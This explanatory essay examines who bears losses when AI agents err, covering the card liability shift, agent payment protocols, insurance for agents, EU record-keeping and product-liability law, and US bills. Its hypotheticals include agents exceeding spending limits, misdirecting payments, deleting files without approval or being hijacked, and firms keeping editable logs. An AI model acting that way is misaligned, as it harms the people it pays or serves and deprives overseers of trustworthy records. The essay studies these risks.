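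Hayashi suggests that skimming, in which criminals hide a device in a card reader to copy magnetic stripes, may explain part of the increase. Chip cards still have a stripe so that they work in old terminals. A criminal can copy the stripe onto a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a modern terminal may read the stripe when the chip fails.

The history of HTTPS suggests using evidence that old software can ignore, such as an attestation attached to an ordinary payment instruction. Chip cards show the drawback of that approach. An attacker can leave out the attestation if the bank still accepts instructions without one. The bank would eventually have to refuse unattested instructions, or at least treat them with more suspicion.

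American issuers also chose a weaker system than issuers in most other countries. Their credit cards generally needed a signature instead of a PIN, partly because PINs require more customer support. A chip alone doesn't stop someone from using a stolen card. On the debit networks that Hayashi studied, fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled between 2015 and 2021, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000.

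### Who paid in the end

In the first year after the shift, merchants' in-person fraud losses rose from about $1 to $7 per $10,000 of sales. Hayashi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the new rule, since fraud on magnetic-stripe payments had not increased. Their samples from before and after the shift did not cover the same processors, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* shows how debit card losses, including online fraud, changed over a longer period. Multiplying each party's share by the total gives its loss per $10,000 of sales:

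| | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $3.00 (38.3%) | $8.80 (49.9%) |
| Issuers | $4.70 (59.8%) | $5.00 (28.3%) |
| Cardholders | $0.10 (under 1.8%) | $3.80 (21.8%) |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Issuers' losses barely changed relative to sales, while merchants and cardholders bore nearly all of the increase. The liability shift explains only part of this, because online sales also grew and merchants were already liable for most online fraud.

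Merchants may also pay for the issuers' share of fraud losses. They pay a fee on each debit purchase, and the federal cap on that fee for large banks includes $5 per $10,000 of sales. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* argues that this part of the fee is meant to cover the average bank's fraud losses, so merchants pay for fraud twice. The coalition lobbies for merchants, but the amount closely matches what issuers lost in 2023. Merchants can raise their prices, so shoppers probably bear some of the cost of the fraud and the terminals.

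The rise in cardholders' losses is harder to explain, because the 2015 rule didn't change their liability. Hayashi suggests that more people may be reporting fraud too late to get a full refund, or that issuers may have become stricter about refunds. Stricter refund decisions would let issuers avoid losses without preventing any fraud.

### What happened when banks could blame customers

Anderson warned about this behaviour in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). He had studied cash-machine fraud as an expert for customers who were suing British banks. When customers complained, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. In the United States, the bank had the burden of proof. This rule cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year in false claims and encouraged banks to invest in cryptography and cameras.

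This practice also hid the faults from the banks. Branch staff turned complaints away, so the banks had no central record that would have shown a pattern. Bank employees who stole cards and PINs often used them at cash machines near the victim's home. The banks argued that a security fault would produce disputes all over the country, so they took the local pattern as proof that customers had been careless.

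In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. During the lawsuit, the official estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000. Anderson guessed one in 10,000, which would give someone who used a cash machine weekly for 50 years about a one-in-four chance of a problem. Anderson later concluded in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk.

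In the abstract of their 2014 paper, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Dispute Resolution Systems for Security Protocols* (2014), Steven Murdoch and Anderson conclude that EMV, the protocol chip cards use, does not produce adequate evidence for resolving disputes. They propose five principles for designing better systems. Financial Cryptography's *Why Dispute Resolution is hard* (2014) lists the first as "retention and disclosure", which means that records must survive and people outside the bank must be able to examine them. A large company can demand a voucher for an unexplained debit and get its money back if the bank has none, but Anderson found that an ordinary cash-machine customer could not.

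These cases support the idea that liability works best when it falls on a party that can prevent the loss. A merchant could buy a chip reader, and many did. The supermarket chain waiting for certification could do nothing more, so making it pay didn't improve security. A customer can protect a PIN but can't stop a bank employee from stealing it.

Both sides may not need access to the evidence. American banks controlled the records of disputed withdrawals, but the rule still worked because the banks also had the burden of proof and lost the money if their records were poor. The 2015 shift avoided most arguments over evidence because it depended on a simple fact, whether the terminal could read chips. A bookkeeping firm that controls its agent's logs could either share reliable receipts with its clients or accept the loss whenever it can't prove what happened. If it can withhold the logs and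 require the client to prove a fault, it has little reason to improve either the agent or the records.

### Purchases by AI agents

Card networks and technology companies are now building systems for agents that shop on a person's behalf. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and State of AI reports more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. AP2 records what a user has authorised in digitally signed "mandates". Users can approve a particular basket of goods if they are present, or sign instructions in advance, such as a price limit, if they will be absent.

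Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses a directory of agents to help merchants distinguish verified agents from other automated traffic. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme replaces the card number with an "Agentic Token" that links a particular agent to a particular user, so the agent can pay without handling the real card number.

| System | What it helps to verify | What can remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
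| AP2 | What the user authorised | Whether the agent understood vague instructions |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That a recognised agent is making the request | Whether the user wanted this purchase |
| Agent Pay | That the agent has permission to use this user's card | Whether the agent chose the right item |

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a hotel for up to $300, and it books one for $500. A signed mandate stating the limit would show that the agent exceeded its authority. If the merchant could read the limit before accepting the booking, the merchant could also have prevented the mistake. But if the customer had asked only for "a good hotel near the station", the mandate would not show who was right. None of the three systems is designed to prove which model the agent ran or why it chose that hotel.

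Existing rules are clearer when a criminal uses stolen card details. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reported in June that agent purchases fall by default under the rules for online and other remote sales, with no liability shift for merchants. The merchant would therefore generally lose the $500, even if it had checked the agent's identity. In 2015, by contrast, a merchant could avoid losses from counterfeit cards by buying a chip reader.

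The rules are less settled when a genuine agent makes a mistake. The law firm FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* found that by April 2026 Visa's rulebook expressly covered agent purchases, requiring identity checks and a token issued for the purpose. Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents, so lawyers had to work from older rules about stored cards and disputes. According to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, Visa also requires defined payment instructions and an acknowledgement of the cardholder's responsibility. That acknowledgement could make the customer pay for an agent's mistake, though it's unclear to what extent. Worldpay, a large payment processor, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that beyond straightforward fraud, it is largely unresolved how losses are divided among merchants, issuers and agent platforms.

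American Express has gone furthest, promising to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, according to TechRound. The promise gives customers a reason to choose registered agents, and gives American Express a reason to be careful about which agents it registers. But it doesn't move losses to whichever party failed to adopt a safeguard, and no network appears to have announced a rule for agents that does. Visa says the industry still needs agent attestation, verifiable signatures of a user's intent, and liability frameworks for purchases with no human present.

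A card network could adapt the 2015 rule fairly directly. If an issuer supported signed mandates and a merchant ignored them, the merchant would pay for any purchase a mandate would have ruled out. If the merchant checked the mandate and the purchase fell within it, the loss would pass to the issuer or the agent's operator. The operator is the hardest party to include because it may have no contract with the network. But it may also be the only party able to correct the agent's mistakes. A rule that divided losses only between merchants and issuers could therefore repeat the supermarket's problem.

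The dispute process would also need to change. TinyFish notes that the public dispute guides of Visa and Mastercard have no reason code for agent purchases, and that dispute files have no field for the contents of a mandate. A merchant with a valid signed mandate could therefore have no standard way to submit it. Visa's rules require order confirmations to be available for 120 days, but Hayashi and colleagues found that some chargebacks take more than a year to resolve. The parties would therefore need to preserve the evidence as soon as a dispute began.

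Even complete card rules would not cover much of what the bookkeeping firm does, because it pays suppliers by bank transfer. A card network can't charge back a $10,000 transfer made that way. The firm's share of the loss depends on its contract with the client, any insurance it has bought, and the law.

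## Insurance for AI agents

If the bookkeeping firm insures itself against misdirected payments, the insurer takes over much of the loss and has a reason to prevent it. The insurer could charge less to firms that check their agents' payments, and the discount could pay for the check. But the insurer would have to know how much the check reduces losses and whether the firm uses it, and insurers currently know little about either.

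### How a discount could pay for a check

An insurer estimates the claims it will pay and adds a loading, which covers its running costs, its profit and the capital it holds in case claims are worse than expected:

premium = expected loss + loading

A safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the premium by more than it costs. In the earlier example with invented figures, checking a million payments a year cost $20,000 and prevented ten losses of $10,000 each. Suppose also that the agent would misdirect 15 payments a year without the check, and that the insurer adds a loading of 40% of the expected loss. The value of the check then depends on how much of each loss the firm owes to its clients:

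| Firm's share of losses | Premium without the check | Premium with the check | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $210,000 | $70,000 | $140,000 |
| A fifth | $42,000 | $14,000 | $28,000 |
| A tenth | $21,000 | $7,000 | $14,000 |

The firm should buy the check in the first two cases but not the third. Insurance can't make up for a contract that leaves nine tenths of the loss with the client, because the insurer only covers what the firm owes. Insurance does lower the share of losses a firm must bear before the check is worth $20,000, but only a little, from a fifth to a seventh, because the check also reduces the loading. This advantage would disappear if the loading were a fixed sum.

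The table also assumes that the insurer passes on the whole saving. If the insurer doubted the check and passed on only a tenth, even a firm that bore every loss would get a $14,000 discount and would decline.

### What the insurer can't see

Suppose every firm says it uses the check, but only half of them do. An insurer that can't tell them apart would have to charge every firm the average, $140,000. The careful firms would pay twice what their risk justifies, so some would go without insurance. Careless firms would then make up a larger share of the insurer's customers, and it would have to raise its price towards $210,000. Economists call this adverse selection, the insurance version of the market for lemons.

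In this example, proof that the check is running would be worth up to $70,000 a year to a careful firm. The machine with a TEE that Jin and colleagues rented cost about $1,600 a year more than a small ordinary one. The firm would also have to pay engineers to set it up and make sure no payment could bypass the check, but the proof might still be a bargain. An insurer that charged less for firms with proof would therefore give the firm a reason to buy it.

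The other problem is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If the policy covers every loss in full and the premium is fixed for the year, the firm can save $20,000 by turning off the check, and the insurer can expect $100,000 more in claims. A deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself, would discourage this if it exceeded $2,000 per misdirected payment, because the ten extra errors would then cost the firm more than it saved.

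An insurer could also monitor its customers. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of motor insurers, which use telematics devices to record how customers drive. Execution receipts could similarly record what an agent does, as long as the firm couldn't rewrite them. They could show the insurer that a firm had turned off the check in March, which a questionnaire filled in every January would not.

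Insurers are far from doing this kind of monitoring. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market found that insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI in its ordinary business, and collected little data about it (cited in Allen (2026), *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS).

### When one model fails at many firms

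Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its annual payout will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the firms use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that this model fails at every firm at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails. If holding $1 billion in reserve costs 5% a year, that adds $50,000 to each firm's annual premium, five times the expected loss.

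The danger is realistic because a few companies supply most of the models. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers. They advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at a model provider until the industry can measure and share that risk.

Attestation would help an insurer count how many of its customers run a particular model, but it wouldn't make the model less likely to fail. It could even add a shared weakness, since a flaw in one chip maker's TEE would cast doubt on the evidence from every customer that used it. Runtime enforcement is more useful here because it works outside the model. If each firm's payment system capped an agent's losses at $100,000, the worst case in the example would fall from $1 billion to $100 million.

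### What firms can buy in late 2026

Most insurance for AI agents is "silent", meaning that an older policy neither includes nor excludes AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports that silent cover may account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents. The estimate comes from a report by Trout and colleagues. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents and would benefit if businesses replaced silent cover with explicit policies.

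American insurers are responding mainly with exclusions. ISO, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced one for generative AI in January 2026. It applies to general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 2,369 such exclusion records were in force across 49 states by mid-2026. But an insurer can file an exclusion without applying it to any customer. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

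Allen counts more than 60 insurers that have filed AI exclusions and reports that state commissioners approved over 80% of requests. The broadest wording, from W.R. Berkley, excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The bookkeeping firm could lose its cover for a claim just because the client alleges that an agent made the mistake. Some exclusions also apply to errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes and so matter more to a bookkeeper than general liability does. ISO's owner, Verisk, confirmed in July that it was working on further exclusions for agents.

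Most cyber insurers are explaining how existing cover applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report. It describes MSIG, QBE and Beazley as reviewing their wording. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) reports that in September Beazley added a "clarifying endorsement" to its cyber policy to explain how it treats AI-related attacks.

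Clearer wording may still not help the bookkeeping firm. Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier is using access the firm gave it. Claims Journal reports that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat the decision as a non-cyber event. A crime policy may cover lost money, but Allen notes that most businesses don't have one. The insurer AXA XL has named four scenarios that involve different policies: deepfake payment fraud, data breaches, defective outputs and outages at AI providers. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that AXA XL did not specify which policy would pay for each.

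Some British insurers have begun to offer affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI, while American insurers concentrate on excluding it, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. CFC added affirmative AI cover to an intellectual property policy in September, McGee (2026) reports in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*. This cover would help a firm whose agent infringed a copyright, but not one whose agent misdirected a payment.

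Cowbell's new policy for small and medium-sized American businesses fits the bookkeeping firm much better. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that it will go on sale on 1 January 2027. The policy pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or going outside established controls. It can cover money lost through a payment made in such an incident, as well as the cost of investigating and preserving evidence.

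To claim under a policy like this, the firm may have to show what it had authorised the agent to do and which control failed. With execution receipts, it could show this quickly. Insurers may therefore come to value good records for handling claims before they are ready to offer discounts for them. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

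### What insurers ask for

Insurers that already offer AI cover rely on several kinds of evidence:

| Insurer | Cover | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Up to $50 million for AI agents | Certification against its AIUC-1 standard, with quarterly outside evaluations |
| Munich Re | Pays if a model performs worse than an agreed target | Measured accuracy or error rate |
| Beazley | Cover for businesses that use AI | Structured questions about how the business governs AI |

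AIUC-1 comes closest to a requirement for verifiable execution. The Cloud Security Alliance says it assesses a particular deployment of an agent, not just the company's general policies. One control, D003, calls for firms to prevent unsafe or unauthorised tool calls. Aguardic, which sells compliance software, checks each call against a list of allowed tools and limits and blocks those that fail. This is runtime enforcement, but the evidence Aguardic supplies for it is logs and records of blocked actions, not attestation.

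The standard requires less of the logs themselves. myctrl.tools, which reproduces its text, lists log storage as a core item. A firm should set retention periods, remove sensitive data and control who can see the logs. A screenshot of the settings is typical evidence. Tamper-evident logs that outsiders can verify are supplemental, listed among what a firm's controls "may include". A firm could therefore meet the core item with logs it can alter.

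Insurers say publicly that they use questionnaires, performance tests and audits. One of them also asks about blocking unsafe actions, through AIUC-1. None of these insurers has announced a discount or a requirement for attestation or tamper-evident logs, and Cowbell's announcement doesn't list any safeguard that a customer must have. An insurer could still privately consider such evidence when setting a price, but a firm deciding whether to invest in attestation can't count on that.

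Trout and colleagues want insurers to go further and base prices on an agent's safeguards and test scores. They also suggest that insurers work with model providers to monitor customers' controls. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows why detailed records could be valuable. On 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, controls based on those records cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. An insurer couldn't apply that figure to the bookkeeping firm, because coding mistakes differ from misdirected payments. The insurer would also need some assurance that the firm hadn't edited the records.

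### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance has already tested whether insurers can make their customers safer. Applicants fill in long questionnaires about their safeguards and pay less if these are good, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a commentary published by OECD.AI. After heavy losses from ransomware, insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' anxiety about cyberattacks with making this safeguard standard.

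The wider record of cyber insurance is weaker. Allen summarises a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurance largely failed to govern security. Insurers competed by offering low prices and broad cover, and their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the criminals. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore had already questioned in 2020 whether insurance governs security well.

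Both accounts can be true. Multi-factor authentication is a cheap, standard product, and an insurer can ask about it in one question. It is much harder to tell from a form whether a company manages its security well. In Allen's view, cyber insurers lacked tools to see inside their customers' systems, a systematic pool of incident data and common standards to audit against. Verifiable execution could provide such tools for agents, but competition could still tempt insurers to ignore what they saw. An insurer that demanded attestation might lose customers to rivals that required only a questionnaire.

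If insurance for agents follows the same path, insurers will probably wait until they have suffered losses before requiring safeguards, and will start with simple ones, such as a person's approval for large payments. They can't just reuse their cyber questionnaires. Hinton reports that Erin Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 and would have helped only partly in the other 28. Kenneally classified the incidents herself, and her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell evidence to insurers, but her explanation is convincing. Multi-factor authentication can confirm who logged in, but not whether an agent's payment was within its authority.

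### Allen's four proposals

Allen wants the American government to help build what cyber insurers lacked, starting with a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report routine incidents anonymously, with some legal protection, as pilots have reported near misses to NASA since 1976. A new law would require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Allen puts the database first because his other proposals depend on its data.

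The second is a working group of state insurance commissioners and federal agencies. It would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and identify the resulting gaps in cover. It would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI risk, excludes it or doesn't mention it. Lloyd's ordered a similar declaration for cyber risk in 2019. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but the bookkeeping firm would at least learn that it wasn't covered before it made a claim.

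Allen's third proposal deals with correlated losses. He would copy American nuclear insurance, where each operator covers the first part of a loss, the industry shares the next part and the government backs both. Trout and colleagues sketch a version for AI with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Because companies lose their own money first, they still have a reason to prevent accidents.

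The fourth would reward verification most directly. The government would license independent organisations to check AI systems against measurable standards, and a company whose system passed would gain a legal benefit. Connecticut plans a voluntary pilot from July 2027. Allen argues that an insurance commissioner could create demand for verification by encouraging insurers to charge less to cover verified systems.

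The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose lenient credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but an insurer would have a better incentive to hire a careful verifier, because the insurer would pay for any problem the verifier missed. Allen's paper also has a conflict of interest, since the nonprofit Fathom both funded it and developed the idea of licensed verifiers.

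The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the market needs this much help. They think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. They may be right about the supply of insurance, but the cyber market grew large without insurers learning to verify their customers' security.

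### The data needed to price verification

To offer a fair discount for a safeguard, an insurer would have to know how often agents with and without it cause losses, and how large those losses are. Lists of incidents don't provide this. Allen cites a count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, but nobody can turn that into a rate without knowing how many agents were in use and what tasks they performed. For payment agents, an insurer would need the number and value of payments, the model and version, the safeguards actually running, and the cause and size of each loss.

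Small firms would have to pool their data. At the error rates in the earlier example, a firm making 10,000 payments a year would misdirect one about every seven years without the check and every 20 years with it. An insurer would need about 200 such firms in each group to have a 90% chance of distinguishing that difference from luck within a year. It would need many more firms if the benefit were smaller, or if it were studying a rarer and more expensive kind of loss.

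Even then, firms that choose to buy a safeguard may be more careful in other ways, so simply comparing them with other firms would overstate the safeguard's effect. The insurer could avoid this by paying for the check at a randomly chosen half of its customers. To price attestation separately from the check, it would also have to compare firms that proved they ran the check with firms that only said they did.

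Claims data would go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so claims from three years ago would describe very different agents. They propose using test results in place of some of the missing claims history. Palumbo and colleagues' tests of FORGE, for example, measured how much its rules reduced the success of attacks. But an insurer would still need to know how often real attackers try. Runtime enforcement could help estimate this, because it leaves a record of each payment it blocks, and these near-losses should be much more common than claims.

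## European and American law on records and liability

Legislators can act without waiting for insurers to collect claims data. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, already requires record-keeping, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI used for purposes such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness (Annex III). Paying a company's suppliers isn't a listed purpose, so the requirement normally wouldn't apply to the bookkeeping firm's agent.

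### What the AI Act's logs have to show

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks, follow how the system performs after sale and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for other high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Logs for biometric identification must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

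Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes. Authorities can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale.

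None of these articles requires tamper-evident logs or attestation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter how they work, but a provider that edits its own logs is not a third party. Authorities can fine a company that gives them false information, but they first have to discover that it is false. The records kept under the Act are therefore the kind of self-report that Figuera objected to.

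An accurate log may still omit important facts. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures arise in how people and the AI interact. For example, a recruiter may think a colleague has reviewed the rejected applicants when nobody has. The log would record each score correctly but would not show that the review never happened.

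The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It cites late technical standards, among other delays. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028. How long the exemption lasts may depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

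### Suing over defective software

The AI Act gives logs to authorities, but people who suffer harm may also need them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, helps them get evidence. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

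The bookkeeping firm's client could not use the directive to recover a misdirected payment. Companies can't claim under it, and individuals can claim only for death, injury, property damage or data loss. Property and data used for work are largely excluded, and a loss of money alone doesn't qualify. The client would have to rely on its contract and national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have eased access to evidence in fault-based claims, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

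To see how the new rules work, suppose a company sells consumers an AI agent that tidies their home computers, and the agent deletes one customer's family photographs. A specialist recovers them for €3,000. The customer says the agent never asked her permission, but the company says she approved the deletion.

She first has to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the missing files and proof that the agent had access to them. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical evidence in a form that people can easily understand. What happens next depends on the company's records:

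| Company's records | Likely effect on the case |
|---|---|
| It has a log but withholds it | The court presumes a defect, and the company has to disprove it |
| It never kept a log | It has nothing to withhold, so the customer may need another way to prove a defect |
| It produces a log that it could have edited | The court has to decide whether to believe the log |
| It produces an approval signed by a key on the customer's own device | The company has strong evidence that she approved the deletion |

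If the company's design requires a signed approval for every deletion and the company can't produce one, that would support the customer. A signed approval would narrow the dispute to whether the wording of the request on her screen was misleading, and both sides can read that wording.

A company with no log can still lose. The court must also presume a defect if the customer shows an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. It must do the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. Someone harmed by a high-risk system could argue that a missing log means the product failed such a requirement, but a court might decide that logging only helps to investigate damage, not prevent it. The company can try to rebut any of these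 presumptions.

The logs may also be gone by the time a customer sues. She has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, but a company may lawfully delete even a high-risk system's logs after six months. A company that expected claims would be wise to keep favourable records longer, but could still delete on schedule any it expected to be unfavourable.

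The directive also affects companies that sell safeguards. When a product is meant to prevent damage, courts deciding whether it is defective must consider whether it failed to do so. The seller of a guardrail like the one Jin and colleagues tested, which missed 46% of unsafe messages, could find it hard to defend a broad promise of safety. If a hacker and a defect together cause the damage, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker.

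### Three American bills

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI, but Congress has three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Evidence it would require | What the government could do with it |
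|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Tests by government evaluators working inside AI companies, before internal or public use | Block models that are unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Assessments by independent verification organisations | Grant or refuse approval, which a model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Assessments by independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

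Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Andrew Freedman praised the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He heads Fathom, the nonprofit that proposed the idea of licensed verifiers, and wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes. Without that accountability, verifiers might compete by being lenient.

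All this evidence concerns how a model behaves in tests. The bookkeeping firm's bank could learn from it that the government considered a model safe enough to release, but not whether the firm was running that model or whether a payment followed the client's rules.

The SAFE AI Act draft is more relevant to the payment because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose the bookkeeping agent sends a supplier's $10,000 to a stranger. If the supplier could sue the provider under this rule, they might dispute whether the action was unintended. The provider would want to show that the firm's own policy had allowed the payment, and a receipt recording the policy and the decision would be good evidence.

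The rule could therefore lead providers to ask for receipts, which they currently have little reason to do. A provider might refuse to serve deployers that don't keep receipts, or charge them more. But the provider still couldn't set each client's payment limits, so it would pay for some mistakes that the bookkeeping firm could have prevented more cheaply.

Other proposals deal with lawsuits directly. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would impose strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The bill would also void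 contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses, so a provider could not use such a contract to pass the supplier's claim back to the bookkeeping firm.

None of these proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act has just one Republican backer. Most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The White House has moved faster on testing. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

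The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works more directly on agents. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, limit what they may do and record their actions. NIST can't usually force private companies to follow its standards, but a contract or procurement rule can refer to them, and a court may use them to judge whether a firm took reasonable care.

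### Records that help the other side

Liability is supposed to make firms more careful, but it may also make them keep fewer records. A receipt that proves an agent broke its rules helps anyone suing the firm, so the firm's lawyers may reasonably advise against creating it.

Leaving aside what records cost, the company that sells the tidying agent saves money in court by keeping them only if customers would otherwise win more cases than they deserve to. Suppose customers bring 100 disputes a year over €3,000 each, and the agent was at fault in 60. With conclusive records, the company loses those 60 cases and pays €180,000. Without records, it pays €90,000 if customers can prove only 30 cases, but €270,000 if courts are suspicious of missing records and customers win 90.

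Existing law deals better with the destruction of records than with the failure to create them. In American federal courts, a party that should have preserved electronic evidence for a lawsuit can face sanctions for losing it. A judge can tell the jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A company that never recorded its agent's actions, or that routinely deleted logs before anyone complained, will usually avoid that instruction. The European presumption has a similar gap, because it penalises defendants for failing to disclose evidence they have.

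One reply is that records also help a company fix its product. If the receipts let the company trace its mistakes and cut justified claims from 60 to 25, it would pay €75,000, less than the €90,000 it would pay without records. Records help most in this way when mistakes are frequent and share a cause. A company whose agent makes one serious error in ten years learns less from its receipts, and the receipt for that error could ruin it.

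Alternatively, someone else could hold the record. If the bank signed and published encrypted receipts, as Figuera proposes, the bookkeeping firm could refuse to decrypt one but could not deny that it existed, so a court could order disclosure. The bank might worry, though, that the receipts would expose its own mistakes.

Legislators could also protect some records from use in lawsuits, as Allen proposes for routine incident reports. That would encourage honest reporting, but protecting every record would take away evidence victims need. It seems better to protect a company's analysis of what went wrong but leave the underlying receipts open to the court.

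### Firms too small to pay

The economist Steven Shavell described another weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a larger judgment gives it no extra reason to be careful. Firms that could owe more than they own also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because the insurance would partly cover losses they would otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

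A bookkeeping firm with assets of $200,000 might use an agent that can reach $5 million of clients' money, all of which an attacker who took over the agent could steal. A check on the agent that costs $20,000 a year might lower the annual chance of such a theft from 1% to 0.2%. The check would prevent an average of $40,000 in losses a year, so it would be worth its cost to society. But the firm can lose only $200,000, so the check would save it an average of $1,600 a year. Even if the law made the firm fully liable, the firm would need assets of $2.5 million before the check paid for itself.

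Shavell also showed that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. If a court accepted the check as reasonable care, buying it would remove the firm's liability instead of reducing it by four fifths. Assets of $2 million would then be enough to justify buying the check, but assets of $200,000 still would not.

The usual reply is compulsory insurance. A law could require any firm whose agent controls more than a set amount of money to insure against losing it, and insurers could then charge lower premiums to firms that verify the agent's execution. But insurers can't yet price these safeguards well, and a poorly designed policy would pay victims without making anyone more careful.

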